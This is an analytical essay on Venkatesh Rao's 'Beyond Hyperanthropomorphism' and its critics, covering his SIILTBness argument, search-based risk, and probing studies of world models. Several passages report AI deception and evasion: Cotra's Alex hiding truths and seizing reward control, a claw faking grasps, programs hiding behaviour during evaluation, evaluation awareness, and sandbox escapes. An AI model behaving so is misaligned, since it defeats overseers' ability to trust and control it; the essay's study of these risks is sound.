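# Venkatesh Rao's "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" and the replies to it

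## The essay and the ideas it starts from

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay published in August 2022, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao argues that many people's fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is different in kind from their fear of other technologies, and that this special fear makes no sense. He says people arrive at it by taking human qualities that nobody understands well, such as consciousness and general intelligence, and imagining machines that have more of them than people do. He puts this fear on a par with the fear of ghosts. Readers on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, replied that their worry has little to do with those qualities.

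An interviewer at Flux introduces Rao as a writer, independent researcher and consultant, best known for his former blog Ribbonfarm. His archive of the blog holds 1,133 posts from 2007 to 2024, by him and guests. He published the essay in a separate Substack newsletter, called Ribbonfarm Studio until he renamed it Contraptions in October 2024. He still writes about AI safety there, in posts such as "EA Safety" and "The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing", both from September 2026. Since that month he has used AI extensively in writing the newsletter.

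Rao published the essay between August 6 and August 21, 2022. His *Sitemap* lists it after *August 2022 Core Dump*, which he posted on August 6, and the LessWrong link post, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), is dated August 21. The essay now belongs to a series in which Rao looks for a single theory of AI, cryptocurrency, robotics and the metaverse. He probably added it later, because he writes on the series page, *Mediocre Computing*, that he "retconned" older essays into the series, and he didn't post "The Dawn of Mediocre Computing" until December 3, 2022.

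### The view Rao opposes

The view is roughly that engineers will sooner or later build AI systems that can plan, invent and get things done in the world at least as well as people can. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity. Steven Byrnes, who defended the view on LessWrong, pictured AIs that run essentially the same algorithms as the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, but a hundred times faster, and that can copy themselves instantly until there are billions of them. On this view, alignment is unlike other engineering problems because engineers normally learn from their failures, and after a serious failure here they might not get a second attempt.

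Rao names nobody who holds this view. He writes of "AI scaremongers" and "fearmongers", and at least one LessWrong reader had to ask whom he was arguing against. He makes this fairly clear in his comments under the essay, at the newsletter's old Ribbonfarm address, where he refers to "the LW crowd". He also told a critic that he had written the essay to mark the limits of his own interests, and that he expected about as much from a debate across this divide as from one between creationists and evolutionists.

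### Time in place of intelligence

Rao had publicly rejected the view before, writing "There is no AI alignment problem" in a June 2021 Twitter thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*. Much of the thread is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Rao thinks the concept is badly posed, and he doesn't regard humans as general intelligences either. He says that expecting AGI to follow from successes at particular tasks is roughly like believing that better and better airplanes will turn into a time machine. He also compares AGI to the philosopher's stone. Alchemists helped chemistry develop while looking for the stone, and he credits believers in AGI with inspiring some of the people at OpenAI and DeepMind, but by 2021 he thought the belief had begun to obscure the real science.

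Rao's own attempt at the chemistry was the essay "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", which he dates to May 11 in *Superhistory Redux* (2021). It begins with a lesson he draws from a 2009 paper by Google researchers: simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. He argues that humans cannot make much use of this lesson because they cannot pool raw experience. Someone who reads one of his essays gets his conclusions, but not the years of reading and living behind them. Machine-learning systems don't have this limit. Their developers use a lot of computing power once, in training, to digest a mass of recorded experience into a model. The model then needs little computing power to run, and often runs on a phone, so a person can draw on far more experience than fits into a lifetime. Rao calls the stored experience "Artificial Time" and thinks of it as a prosthesis for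 human minds.

His main example is chess. When Magnus Carlsen beat Viswanathan Anand in 2013, Carlsen was 21 years younger, but he had grown up playing against chess programs, and Rao suggests that he was perhaps 200 years old in terms of experience. Rao says that whoever unseats Carlsen will be 2,000. Rao was 46 when he wrote this, and he reckoned that with the right connection to an AI writing assistant he would in effect write like a 1,046-year-old. He says he made the numbers up for rhetorical effect, and he only supposes that someone could find a systematic way to estimate real ones.

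In this picture, the growing power belongs to a person with a tool, and there is no second party whose goals might differ from the person's. In the 2022 essay, Rao says his model leads to no unusual fears and calls for no new kind of risk management. He allows that it might also be nonsense, since people understand time poorly. But parts of the 2021 essay fit poorly with this calm conclusion. Rao describes AIs that gain decades of experience in a week and make decisions in domains where humans have no experience to contribute. He also thinks slowing them down to the speed of human institutions wastes much of their value. A person worried about alignment could accept all of that and become more worried. The hazard Rao does discuss in 2021 is human bias in the training data, which he expects AIs to outgrow.

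### Normal risks and special fears

Rao begins the 2022 essay with the fears he shares. Bridges can collapse, nuclear weapons can end the world, and chemical pollution can destabilise ecosystems. AI, he says, brings more dangers of this sort:

- robots and drones that kill more efficiently than guns and Hellfire missiles
- software that misdiagnoses X-rays
- a remote update that disables whole fleets of Teslas and causes pile-ups
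- trading algorithms that lose billions through bad trades

He puts the usual criticisms of social media algorithms in the same class. He considers all of these normal engineering risks that are "not categorically novel". They may be hard, but he thinks the ordinary methods of engineering risk management can deal with them.

Size plays no part in this division. Nuclear weapons that can end the world stand on the normal side of it, so Rao could grant that AI might kill everyone and still deny that anybody needs a special fear of it. What he rejects is the idea that AI poses a new kind of danger, one that calls for its own concepts and its own discipline of alignment. An opponent who shows only that the death toll could be enormous has therefore not yet disagreed with him. (Whether the ordinary methods of engineers really do take care of nuclear weapons is another matter. Rao takes it for granted.)

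Rao thinks the special fears come from what he calls hyperanthropomorphic projection. Anthropomorphism is the habit of reading human traits into animals and things. In the "hyper" version, people credit AI with "super" versions of traits that they perceive in themselves "in poorly theorized, often ill-posed ways". He lists five of these traits, which he calls pseudo-traits and keeps in scare quotes: sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence.

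Philosophers commonly use "intentionality", one of the five, for a thought's capacity to be about something, but Rao mostly uses it to mean having goals. His example of "super-intentionality" is a machine whose objectives are too complex for people to make out. This matters later because alignment researchers also care about goals.

### Dragons on the chart

Rao calls claims about pseudo-traits such as machine consciousness and superintelligence "philosophical nonsense", an idea he takes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this view, a sentence can be grammatical and easy to read but too badly posed to be true or false. One of Rao's examples is "Water is triangular", which nobody could refute because nobody could say what would count as water having some other shape. Rao thinks the nonsense in talk about super-sentient machines is harder to notice because such talk reads more smoothly.

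To show the harm such talk can do, he compares it to an old sea chart with "here be dragons" written across parts of the ocean. A captain who trusts the chart loads the ship with magic weapons, spell books and incantations for "dragon alignment", but the real dangers are storms and sharks. Some of the cargo may help by luck, since a spear meant for dragons also works on a shark, but the spell on the spear adds nothing. The chart also leads to orders that nobody can carry out, and Rao asks where you would start if someone told you to study and classify dragons.

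The dragon comparison supports a weaker charge than the one Rao is making. "There are dragons in these waters" is a meaningful sentence that sailors found to be false. If fears of AI are like the dragons on the chart, they are also false, and evidence about what AI systems can do ought to decide the matter. Rao wants to show that these fears are meaningless, like "triangular water", so that no evidence bears on them. The lucky spear causes another difficulty. When someone points to useful results from alignment research, it lets Rao reply that the results are real but the theory behind them had nothing to do with it.

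He softens the charge in two places. First, he thinks the case of AI is "not quite as bad" as that of the dragons, because something real lies behind the pseudo-traits. He disagrees here with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, as he reads him, treats the whole phenomenon as non-existent or as a product of confusion. Rao compares the terms to "dark matter" and "dark energy", names that physicists give to parts of equations that seem to work but that nobody fully understands. Better concepts may one day replace "consciousness" and the rest, but he says the present vocabulary is inadequate to the point of uselessness.

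Rao also softens his claim by exempting careful philosophers, such as Ned Block on consciousness and Michael Bratman on intentionality. They are like alchemists who do real chemistry with poor terminology, and they manage it by giving the words narrower senses than people do in casual talk about AI. Rao's target is that casual talk, which he puts at about 90% of the popular discourse, evidently as a guess. But if a narrow definition can make "consciousness" usable for Block, one can presumably make "intelligence" usable for a computer scientist. Rao therefore has to look at how an author uses one of the five words, and cannot dismiss an argument about AI merely because the word appears in it.

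### From Nagel's bat to SIILTBness

Rao turns to the philosopher Thomas Nagel for a better term than the pseudo-traits. Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" is about subjective experience, the way the world seems to a creature living in it. Nagel asks what being a bat is like for the bat. A person could learn how a bat navigates by sonar and imagine hanging upside down in a cave all day, but would only be imagining what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does. Rao regards this distinction as the subtle part of the idea and repeats it in a footnote.

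Rao says a thing has "SIILTBness" if there is "something it is like to be" that thing. He openly assumes, without argument, that all animals above about the complexity of a salamander have it. The boundary's exact location does not matter to him, as long as there is a fuzzy one somewhere.

He then asks how close one creature could come to experiencing what another does. A helmet that turns sonar echoes into pressure on the scalp might give its wearer a slight feel for being a bat. Better gadgets would help, but Rao thinks the main obstacle is memory, because a creature's present experience is mixed with everything it has experienced before. If memories could also be wiped and transplanted, a person could perhaps get close to being a salamander, but a salamander could never do the reverse because its brain is too simple to hold a human's experience.

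Rao does not believe Strong AI, the view that the right computation would be enough for a mind, but he grants it for the sake of argument. On that assumption, he is open to the possibility that a silicon version of a salamander's brain would have SIILTBness. He argues that GPT-3, the OpenAI language model he uses as his standard example, does not have it, because a model trained on internet text lacks the kind of contact with the world that a body in a particular place can give.

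Nagel's readers would recognise most of this, but Rao's definition goes further. He says that SIILTBness brings with it "a coherent quality of experience", which is still more or less Nagel's subject. He also says that it is what the pseudo-trait words "collectively try to point to". Since those words include "general intelligence" and "intentionality", Rao makes subjective experience a condition for having intelligence or intentions in any sense that could support a special fear. He calls it "the key quality required to anchor" such words. He compares talk of a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue, because in both cases there is nobody there to be intelligent.

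Rao argues that SIILTBness has "little to nothing" to do with how intelligent a creature is, and he chose salamanders as his example because they are not clever. He claims that there must be a subject before anyone can sensibly ask how intelligent it is.

Nagel's question does not support that claim. One can agree with everything Nagel says about bats and still leave open whether a thing with no experience could make plans, solve problems or pursue a goal. Rao himself allows that a thermostat has a kind of intentionality simple enough to talk about sensibly, and he does not suggest that there is anything it is like to be a thermostat. He links intelligence to experience through a definition that he calls "idiosyncratic". The definition matters because if intelligence requires a subject of experience, people who fear a superintelligent machine must first explain how there could be something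 it is like to be one. Otherwise, they can set that question aside and talk about what the machine does.

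## The claim that AI fears rest on inflated human traits

Rao turns this definition into a test with two conditions. There must be something it is like to be the machine, and the machine's experience must be "an enhanced entanglement with reality relative to our own", a quality he calls "hyperness". He thinks a special fear of AI makes no sense unless the machine meets both. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

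1. A fear of AI can differ in kind from fears of other technologies only if talk of the machine's "super" traits refers to something coherent.
2. Such talk refers to something coherent only if there is something it is like to be the machine.
3. The machine's experience must also surpass ours in at least one of the pseudo-traits.
4. People with special fears argue about how far machines will surpass us, and skip the question of whether the machines experience anything.
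5. These people have therefore given no coherent reason for a special fear.

The conclusion depends only on premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 2 comes from Rao's definition of SIILTBness, and premise 4 is a claim about what people write, which anyone can check. Most of the replies dispute premise 1. If someone can describe a new kind of danger without mentioning "super" versions of human traits, the argument doesn't apply to that person's fear.

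Rao makes up a scale of sentience to show what skipping the question looks like. On it, a rock scores 0 and a person scores 1. GPT-3 scores 0.8 but might get to 1 with more processors, then to 100, and eventually to a score that would make it a god. He thinks people can read and write sentences like these and convince themselves they are thinking.

### Eight points on the way to superintelligence

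Rao sums up how he suspects sincere people come to fear AI:

1. SIILTBness is what anchors words like "intelligence".
2. The fearful skip it and go straight to particular pseudo-traits.
3. They extrapolate a pseudo-trait from the trend in one measurable component, such as the number of moves a program looks ahead.
4. They turn the number back into the trait, so that twice as many moves ahead means twice the intelligence.
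5. They infer that other pseudo-traits, such as sentience, are growing in parallel.
6. They tacitly put a subject of experience back in and call the result "AGI" or "superintelligence".
7. They predict how this imagined being would behave from the super-traits they have given it.
8. They conclude that it poses a unique threat, which calls for a special remedy called alignment.

The first point is Rao's own thesis, and the other seven describe reasoning he attributes to other people. He says people go through these steps unconsciously, and he grants that their positions vary a lot. The account is hard to test because people who deny reasoning this way can speak only for their conscious reasoning. Readers can still check whether a published argument needs these steps. Points 5 and 6 introduce experience, and an argument only about what machines can do stops before them.

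### Go moves and bus timetables

Rao spends the most effort arguing against inferring a trait from a number. People reason that because thinking two moves ahead is part of human intelligence, thinking 30 moves ahead is part of superintelligence. They then treat AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as proof that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. Rao objects that Go is a closed world, in which a player never has to worry that their picture of the game differs from the game itself. He also thinks that counting moves would rate unintelligent things as intelligent. A printed bus timetable arguably "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead before its moves start to repeat, so by this measure it is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. He compares the inference to arguing that because matter ranges from solid objects to clouds of vapour, there must also be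 ectoplasm, and therefore ghosts.

A LessWrong commenter replied that the timetable fails as soon as anything changes. If roadworks force a diversion next Monday, the timetable will be wrong and cannot correct itself. A Go program, by contrast, picks each move in response to the opponent's last one.

The reply partly supports Rao, since it confirms that counting moves is a poor way to measure intelligence. But it also suggests a better measure, which is how well something keeps doing its job when circumstances change. We can measure that without a theory of experience, and a timetable can't adapt at all. Rao's example therefore shows that we can't infer intelligence from a count of moves alone, but it doesn't refute the idea that some machines are far more capable than others.

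Professional evaluators can be as cautious about such inferences as Rao would like. METR (2026), which tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it said it was uncertain.

Rao doesn't mind people calling a trivial chip's superhuman arithmetic simple intelligence. But he wants people who fear AI to show that "general" intelligence is a coherent analogue to that, and that a machine with enough of it becomes "capable of callously killing you in a very special way". Another LessWrong commenter replied that one machine could win at chess, build a Mars rover and write a good novel. The commenter thinks it could do all three by applying simple principles, such as preferring simpler explanations and updating probabilities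 on new evidence. Human brains already manage many kinds of tasks that evolution never hard-coded into them. In this reply, "general" means good at many different things, but the reply doesn't show that such a machine would kill anyone.

### From thermostats to inscrutable gods

Rao also accuses his opponents of switching between different senses of "intention". When he sets his thermostat to 68°F, he has "aligned" a very simple intelligence with his wishes, and he considers that alignment problem solved. But people also use "intention" for a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and for a godlike intelligence whose goals have 9,321,189 dimensions and are beyond human understanding. Rao calls this a motte-and-bailey manoeuvre, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

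The philosophers Müller and Cannon had made a more precise charge of this sort in 2021. The standard argument for AI risk has one premise about superintelligent AI and another that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon thought that the first was about general intelligence and the second about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This answers the charge of ambiguity, because "intelligence" then has the same meaning throughout. It also means the argument doesn't depend on AI having experiences, unless somebody can show that finding means to an end requires a subject of experience.

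We can define "intention" in a similar way. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy, the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions, has goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because it reacts to the present temperature and predicts nothing. Their example of a system that can have goals in this sense is PlaNet, which generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and estimates how much reward would follow.

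This definition also lets researchers say when a system has the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce during training. When the experimenters later supplied more keys than boxes, the program kept skilfully collecting keys, even though most were useless. The example involves no godlike mind. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far neural networks without a separate planning component pursue goals in this sense. Researchers can investigate this question about mechanisms without first deciding whether the network feels anything.

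### Search with nobody inside

One commenter on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum rejected premise 1 outright, saying that fears of AI don't rest on pseudo-traits. The commenter thought a sufficiently powerful search is dangerous even if there is nothing it is like to be a search process. Search here means going through possible options and keeping those that come closest to a target.

The commenter's everyday example is evolution, which has no feelings or plans but occasionally produces a deadly, contagious virus. Viruses are unlikely to kill everyone because selection favours those that keep copying themselves. The commenter thinks that if virus evolution were a thousand times faster and didn't have this limit, it would kill us all within months.

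The corresponding AI would be a computer of practically unlimited power that searches for robot designs. It would simulate each design's effects on the world and select the design whose effects come closest to the target. That design would be extremely good at whatever the target requires, including convincing people to build it.

The commenter thinks intelligence matters because nobody has such a computer. In the commenter's view, intelligence shrinks a search, and it can be measured by how many bits of evidence the search needs to finish, where each bit halves the number of candidates.

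Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that exactly one design out of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, hits the target. Someone who tests designs blindly and never repeats one will need about 5.5 × 10¹¹ tries on average, which takes about 17 years at a thousand tries per second. But suppose this person can first answer thirty yes-or-no questions about the design, and each correct answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. Only 1,024 designs are left, and testing them takes about half a second on average. A single wrong answer would throw out the right design, so the searcher needs good information about the world. (Whether a model can get it from text is a separate dispute.)

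Rao has two possible responses. The first is his claim that optimisation theory, the mathematics of finding the best option, is a nonsensical way to describe creatures that have SIILTBness. He saves his reasons for later, but the claim doesn't help him here because nobody supposes that a search process is such a creature.

The search for robot designs is a stronger objection to Rao than the virus. The virus shows that something can be dangerous without being conscious, which Rao already believes. He accepts that nuclear weapons could end the world, and he would presumably class a virus with the biological risks he also sets apart from special fears of AI. The search is harder to fit into his view because it can turn up designs that, unlike bridges and bombs, succeed by influencing the people who are supposed to judge them.

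Something similar has happened on a small scale. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 study of digital organisms, which are computer programs that evolve. The programs evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them and to stop an unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. This looks like deception, though nobody would credit the programs with an inner life.

One recent paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), does connect danger with consciousness, arguing that provably non-conscious AI would reduce existential risk. Its most striking example is an AI that regards itself as a utility monster, a being whose welfare counts for so much that morality favours it over everyone else. Such an AI might decide that it ought to kill all humans, and the paper counts this as "an actual alignment success". But the danger in this example comes from the AI,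 or the company that owns it, believing that the AI is conscious, and that belief could be false. Rao could even cite the example in support of his own view, because people who wrongly believed that a machine had an inner life would be helping to create the danger.

### Two accounts from 2022, and measurements since

A response post on LessWrong objected more directly to how Rao describes his opponents. It examined two accounts of how AI might go wrong, by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, and found that neither appeals to sentience, consciousness or experience. Cotra published hers on July 18, 2022, about a month before Rao's essay. Ngo's paper followed in September, and he later revised it with Chan and Mindermann.

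In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide variety of tasks and rewards whatever human judges approve of. Alex becomes good at planning and comes to understand how its own training works. The judges sometimes make mistakes, and then deceiving them earns more reward than honesty, so training favours looking obedient over being obedient. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when a model that had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun would have earned more reward by hiding it.

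Magma then puts huge numbers of copies of Alex to work on research, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. According to Cotra, Alex can now get the most reward by seizing control of the rewards and stopping humans from taking it back. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex will probably learn to be more patient. Cotra calls the story simplified and assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions.

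Ngo and colleagues make much the same argument in machine learning terms, with examples from real systems. In one, human judges rewarded a program for grasping a ball with a claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Like Cotra, they worry about "situational awareness", by which they mean the ability to use facts about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. The term sounds like one of Rao's pseudo-traits, but they warn against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical sense. In the revised paper, they report that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about things such as its own architecture and training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it could tell when people were monitoring it and adapt its behaviour.

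The response post is right about the main arguments, but Cotra comes closer to Rao's target than it suggests. She puts "motivated" and "believes" in scare quotes when she writes about Alex. Yet she also places Alex on a scale of situational awareness that runs from video-game characters and GPT-3 through mice, dogs and schoolchildren, and she says mice plausibly have a "sense of self". This looks a lot like the ladder from rocks to gods, but her scale mostly ranks what a creature can work out about its situation, which is all her argument needs. Rao would have a better case against her assumption that this style of training can produce a model able to do advanced science by itself. She says she won't defend this assumption in the post, and it is the sort of claim about general ability that he wants people to establish.

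Cotra and Ngo were writing about systems that did not yet exist, but developers have since begun to measure some of the relevant behaviour in working models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, in Anthropic's controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI models have also broken out of a test environment and into the systems of a real target, the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts it.

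Tests of sandbox escapes measure a model's behavior, so Anthropic could run them without knowing whether there is anything it is like to be Mythos. This counts against the claim that worries about misaligned AI have no coherent object. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 fits Rao's view better, since it looks like routine engineering to reduce an ordinary fault.

However, it may be less reassuring than it looks. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated behavioural audits, Anthropic's method indicated that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, this awareness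 changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far good test results will carry over to ordinary use. This is close to the problem Cotra described with Alex, although the figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

### Where the complaint fits

Rao's criticism applies better to looser writing about AI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the lines between AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as fluid, and links all three to fears for human survival. It also describes advocates of AGI who think artificial consciousness is obviously on the way, "with superintelligence and singularities in tow". This closely resembles point 5 of Rao's reconstruction, in which progress in one trait is taken as evidence of progress in the others.

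*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, found more mixed views among pessimists. Four speakers argued that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or similar to a human mind, the opposite of what Rao says his opponents assume. Four speakers also predicted a hostile uprising by AIs or robots, and two expected networks of human-like AIs to develop goals that no designer fully understands. An uprising is the kind of lurid scenario Rao has in mind, though it doesn't require consciousness either. These numbers are too small to show which views are typical.

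Some of Rao's critics partly agree with him. The LessWrong response post says that his complaint about language may be fair when applied to mass-media writing. Ngo and colleagues say that most earlier work on the risks of misaligned AI relied on abstract, high-level concepts without grounding them in modern machine learning. Their criticism is milder than Rao's, because an abstract argument can still be true or false.

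Ngo's definition of a goal seems narrow in the way Rao asks for. But because Rao names no opponent and quotes no text, a reader can't tell whether he would count Cotra and Ngo among his careful exceptions or think their arguments fail too.

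## Bodies, training data and contact with the world

Rao allows that machines could have experiences. He thinks the AI systems of 2022 had none because they had the wrong kind of contact with the world, and he tells a story about a salamander to show that being made of silicon may not prevent this.

### The Salamander of Theseus

The story combines the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time, with a thought experiment about replacing neurons that Rao takes from Dennett and Hofstadter's book *The Mind's I*. Someone replaces the brain cells of a living salamander, S, with silicon circuits that do the same job, until S has become a robot salamander, A. Someone also builds a second robot, B, with the same kind of silicon brain, all at once. A and B behave much alike. Rao lists four possible verdicts:

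1. The replacement slowly kills S, and both robots are zombies, which behave like salamanders but experience nothing.
2. A has experience, and B is its zombie twin.
3. B is no zombie, and S comes to experience fully what it is like to be B.
4. Experience emerges in A somewhere along the way, because of its link with the living animal, while B remains a zombie.

Rao finds none of these satisfactory or obviously true. Anyone who says A and B differ has to believe that slow replacement supplies some ingredient that all-at-once construction leaves out, even though the two brains work the same way. He can't think of a good reason why such an ingredient must exist, or why it can't. So he concludes only that a computer brain could have SIILTBness, his term for there being something it is like to be a thing.

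Rao grants Strong AI for the sake of argument, but his conclusion is more cautious than that premise implies. If the right computation is enough for a mind, and both robots run the salamander's computation, then both have minds and only the third verdict can be correct.

B is also a problem for the next part of his argument. It has never hatched, swum or been hungry, but its builders copied the structure of a salamander's brain into its circuits. If B might have experience anyway, a machine can get the necessary structure second-hand, and it is an open question how much of that structure a language model could recover from human writing.

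### How a self emerges

Rao suggests that the missing contact with the world could come from two properties that robots have and disembodied programs lack. The first is situatedness, which means having a particular position in space and time and a boundary with everything else. The second is embodiment, which means consisting of matter that the machine cares about, for example by trying to protect or enlarge it. He calls the two "partially sufficient" for SIILTBness. In his illustrations, a robot is situated if a person could inhabit its body through a virtual-reality headset connected to its sensors and motors, and embodied if damage to its body could register in that person's brain, perhaps as pain.

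Both illustrations describe what a person would feel in the robot's place. A hobbyist who flies a camera drone through a headset already has the first experience, but it doesn't tell him whether the drone feels anything. Rao himself had followed Nagel in distinguishing a person's experience of living like a bat from the bat's own experience.

Rao's main argument is about how a self emerges. He says a creature has SIILTBness exactly to the extent that its experience is "worldlike", meaning that a real world gives the experience enough structure for the creature to sort it into self and not-self. His model is a human baby, whose experience William James called a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Rao thinks this confusion gradually resolves. A growing child has a self with intentions inside a physical boundary, and takes for granted a world outside it. The child sorts perceptions into the two,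 builds mental maps of both, and recognises that some things in that world also have minds. Rao bases this list on his "own n=1 experience".

He thinks this happens because the world is divided that way. Things within reach have three full dimensions, and a child can explore them with hands and mouth. Things farther off shift in predictable ways as the child moves. The senses don't reach the zone beyond the horizon, and everything from the Moon outward looks flat. A brain can use this ordering by distance to work out where its own body ends.

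This is a plausible sketch of child development, but it sets a demanding standard for experience. Rao says the self falls apart without these elements. Yet he assumes that there is something it is like to be a salamander, which presumably doesn't recognise other minds as having experiences. If the list describes only the human kind of experience, a machine could lack several items on it and still experience something.

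### What the internet is about

Rao argues that scraped text and images can't start this process. He says that what a baby sees is about the world around it, but the internet "isn't about anything". He concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3 or DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. At best, he says, such a model might have a surreal, dreamlike experience, perhaps with a sense of time from the order of the training data, but without space, distance, materials or physics.

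Rao's claim that the internet is not about the world is false if taken literally, since a web page about Paris describes a real city. He also makes a more careful claim, that the internet is not about the world "in any coherent way" and is a junk heap of recorded sensations and text by people the model hasn't yet modelled. This version is compatible with the pieces coming from the real world, and it leaves open whether a learner can put them together.

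One LessWrong commenter replied that the internet is connected to the physical world through webcams, microphones, seismographs and telescopes, so a network with access to it could in some ways perceive more than any human. It could also act, by moving robot arms or changing traffic lights. This is a fair point about an AI with live access to such devices, but it doesn't apply to GPT-3, which learned from a stored collection of text. The commenter also suggested that a network's experience might be too alien for people to share, in which case Rao's failure to find anything like a human self in it would prove little.

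The LessWrong response post asked what a text-trained model could do in practice. If it worked out from a message that a colleague had died, could it log on to the florist Interflora, find the family's address and pay for flowers with a credit card its owner had provided? Would it know that flowers are the usual gesture, or might it commission a mausoleum modelled on the one at Halicarnassus? The post took Rao to be predicting that practical obstacles would defeat the model.

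AI agents now handle a good deal of comparable work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version of a business workflow test by the software company Zapier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores highest, with 69%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 67%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as the state of the art in using computers and web browsers. So agents can overcome the hurdles, though they still often fail. A workflow score doesn't show whether an agent with a credit card would have the judgement to buy only the flowers.

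These results don't refute what Rao wrote about GPT-3, because developers now do more than train models on scraped text. OpenAI says Astra also builds on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for what works. Rao could reply that this is a step towards the kind of training he asked for, but in that case his verdict on GPT-3 wouldn't apply to its successors.

### Boards, maps and orbits

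Researchers can test the claim about data more directly by training a network on sequences alone and checking whether it represents the world behind them. They often use a probe, a simple predictor that tries to infer a fact from the network's internal activity. In 2022, Li and colleagues used probes to find the state of the board in a network trained on the moves of Othello games. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 finding that a map of the world can appear when researchers project a language model's internal codes for words onto a suitable plane. This finding counts against Rao's claim, because he lists space among the things that internet data can't supply.

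However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore looked at how networks behave when they learn something new. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted the planets' positions in unfamiliar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = G·m₁·m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

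To see what law the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's answers for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the formulas did not depend on the distance to the sun. When they ran the software on the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

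The results for Othello were similar. The networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong. The reconstructed board still allowed the right set of legal moves, so the network had learned enough of the board to pick a move.

They also gave networks small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board position. One score measured whether a network gave the same answer for games that had reached the same position, and another measured whether it gave different answers for different positions. A perfect network would score 1 on both. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 and 0.624 after training on Othello games. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves had not made the network any better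 at using the board position in new tasks.

These findings support Rao's suspicion that a system can be fluent without having a coherent picture of the world, but they fit his explanation less well. The planetary data described objects moving through space over time, which is much the kind of structure he says internet data lacks, and the network still did not learn the law.

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

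What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, probes could recover the shape of each planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipses less well (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions made the better predictions. Liu and colleagues compare it to Kepler, who described the ellipses, and the other network to Newton, who explained them.

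The evidence came from probes, so it didn't show that either network would apply its knowledge to a new task. But the two networks formed different internal representations from the same orbits, depending on a design choice, and in his argument Rao considers only the data.

### Worldlike training

Rao doesn't insist on a robot body. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, because it went from playing random games against itself to defeating human players. He thinks this gave it an experience of time and a very limited sort of world.

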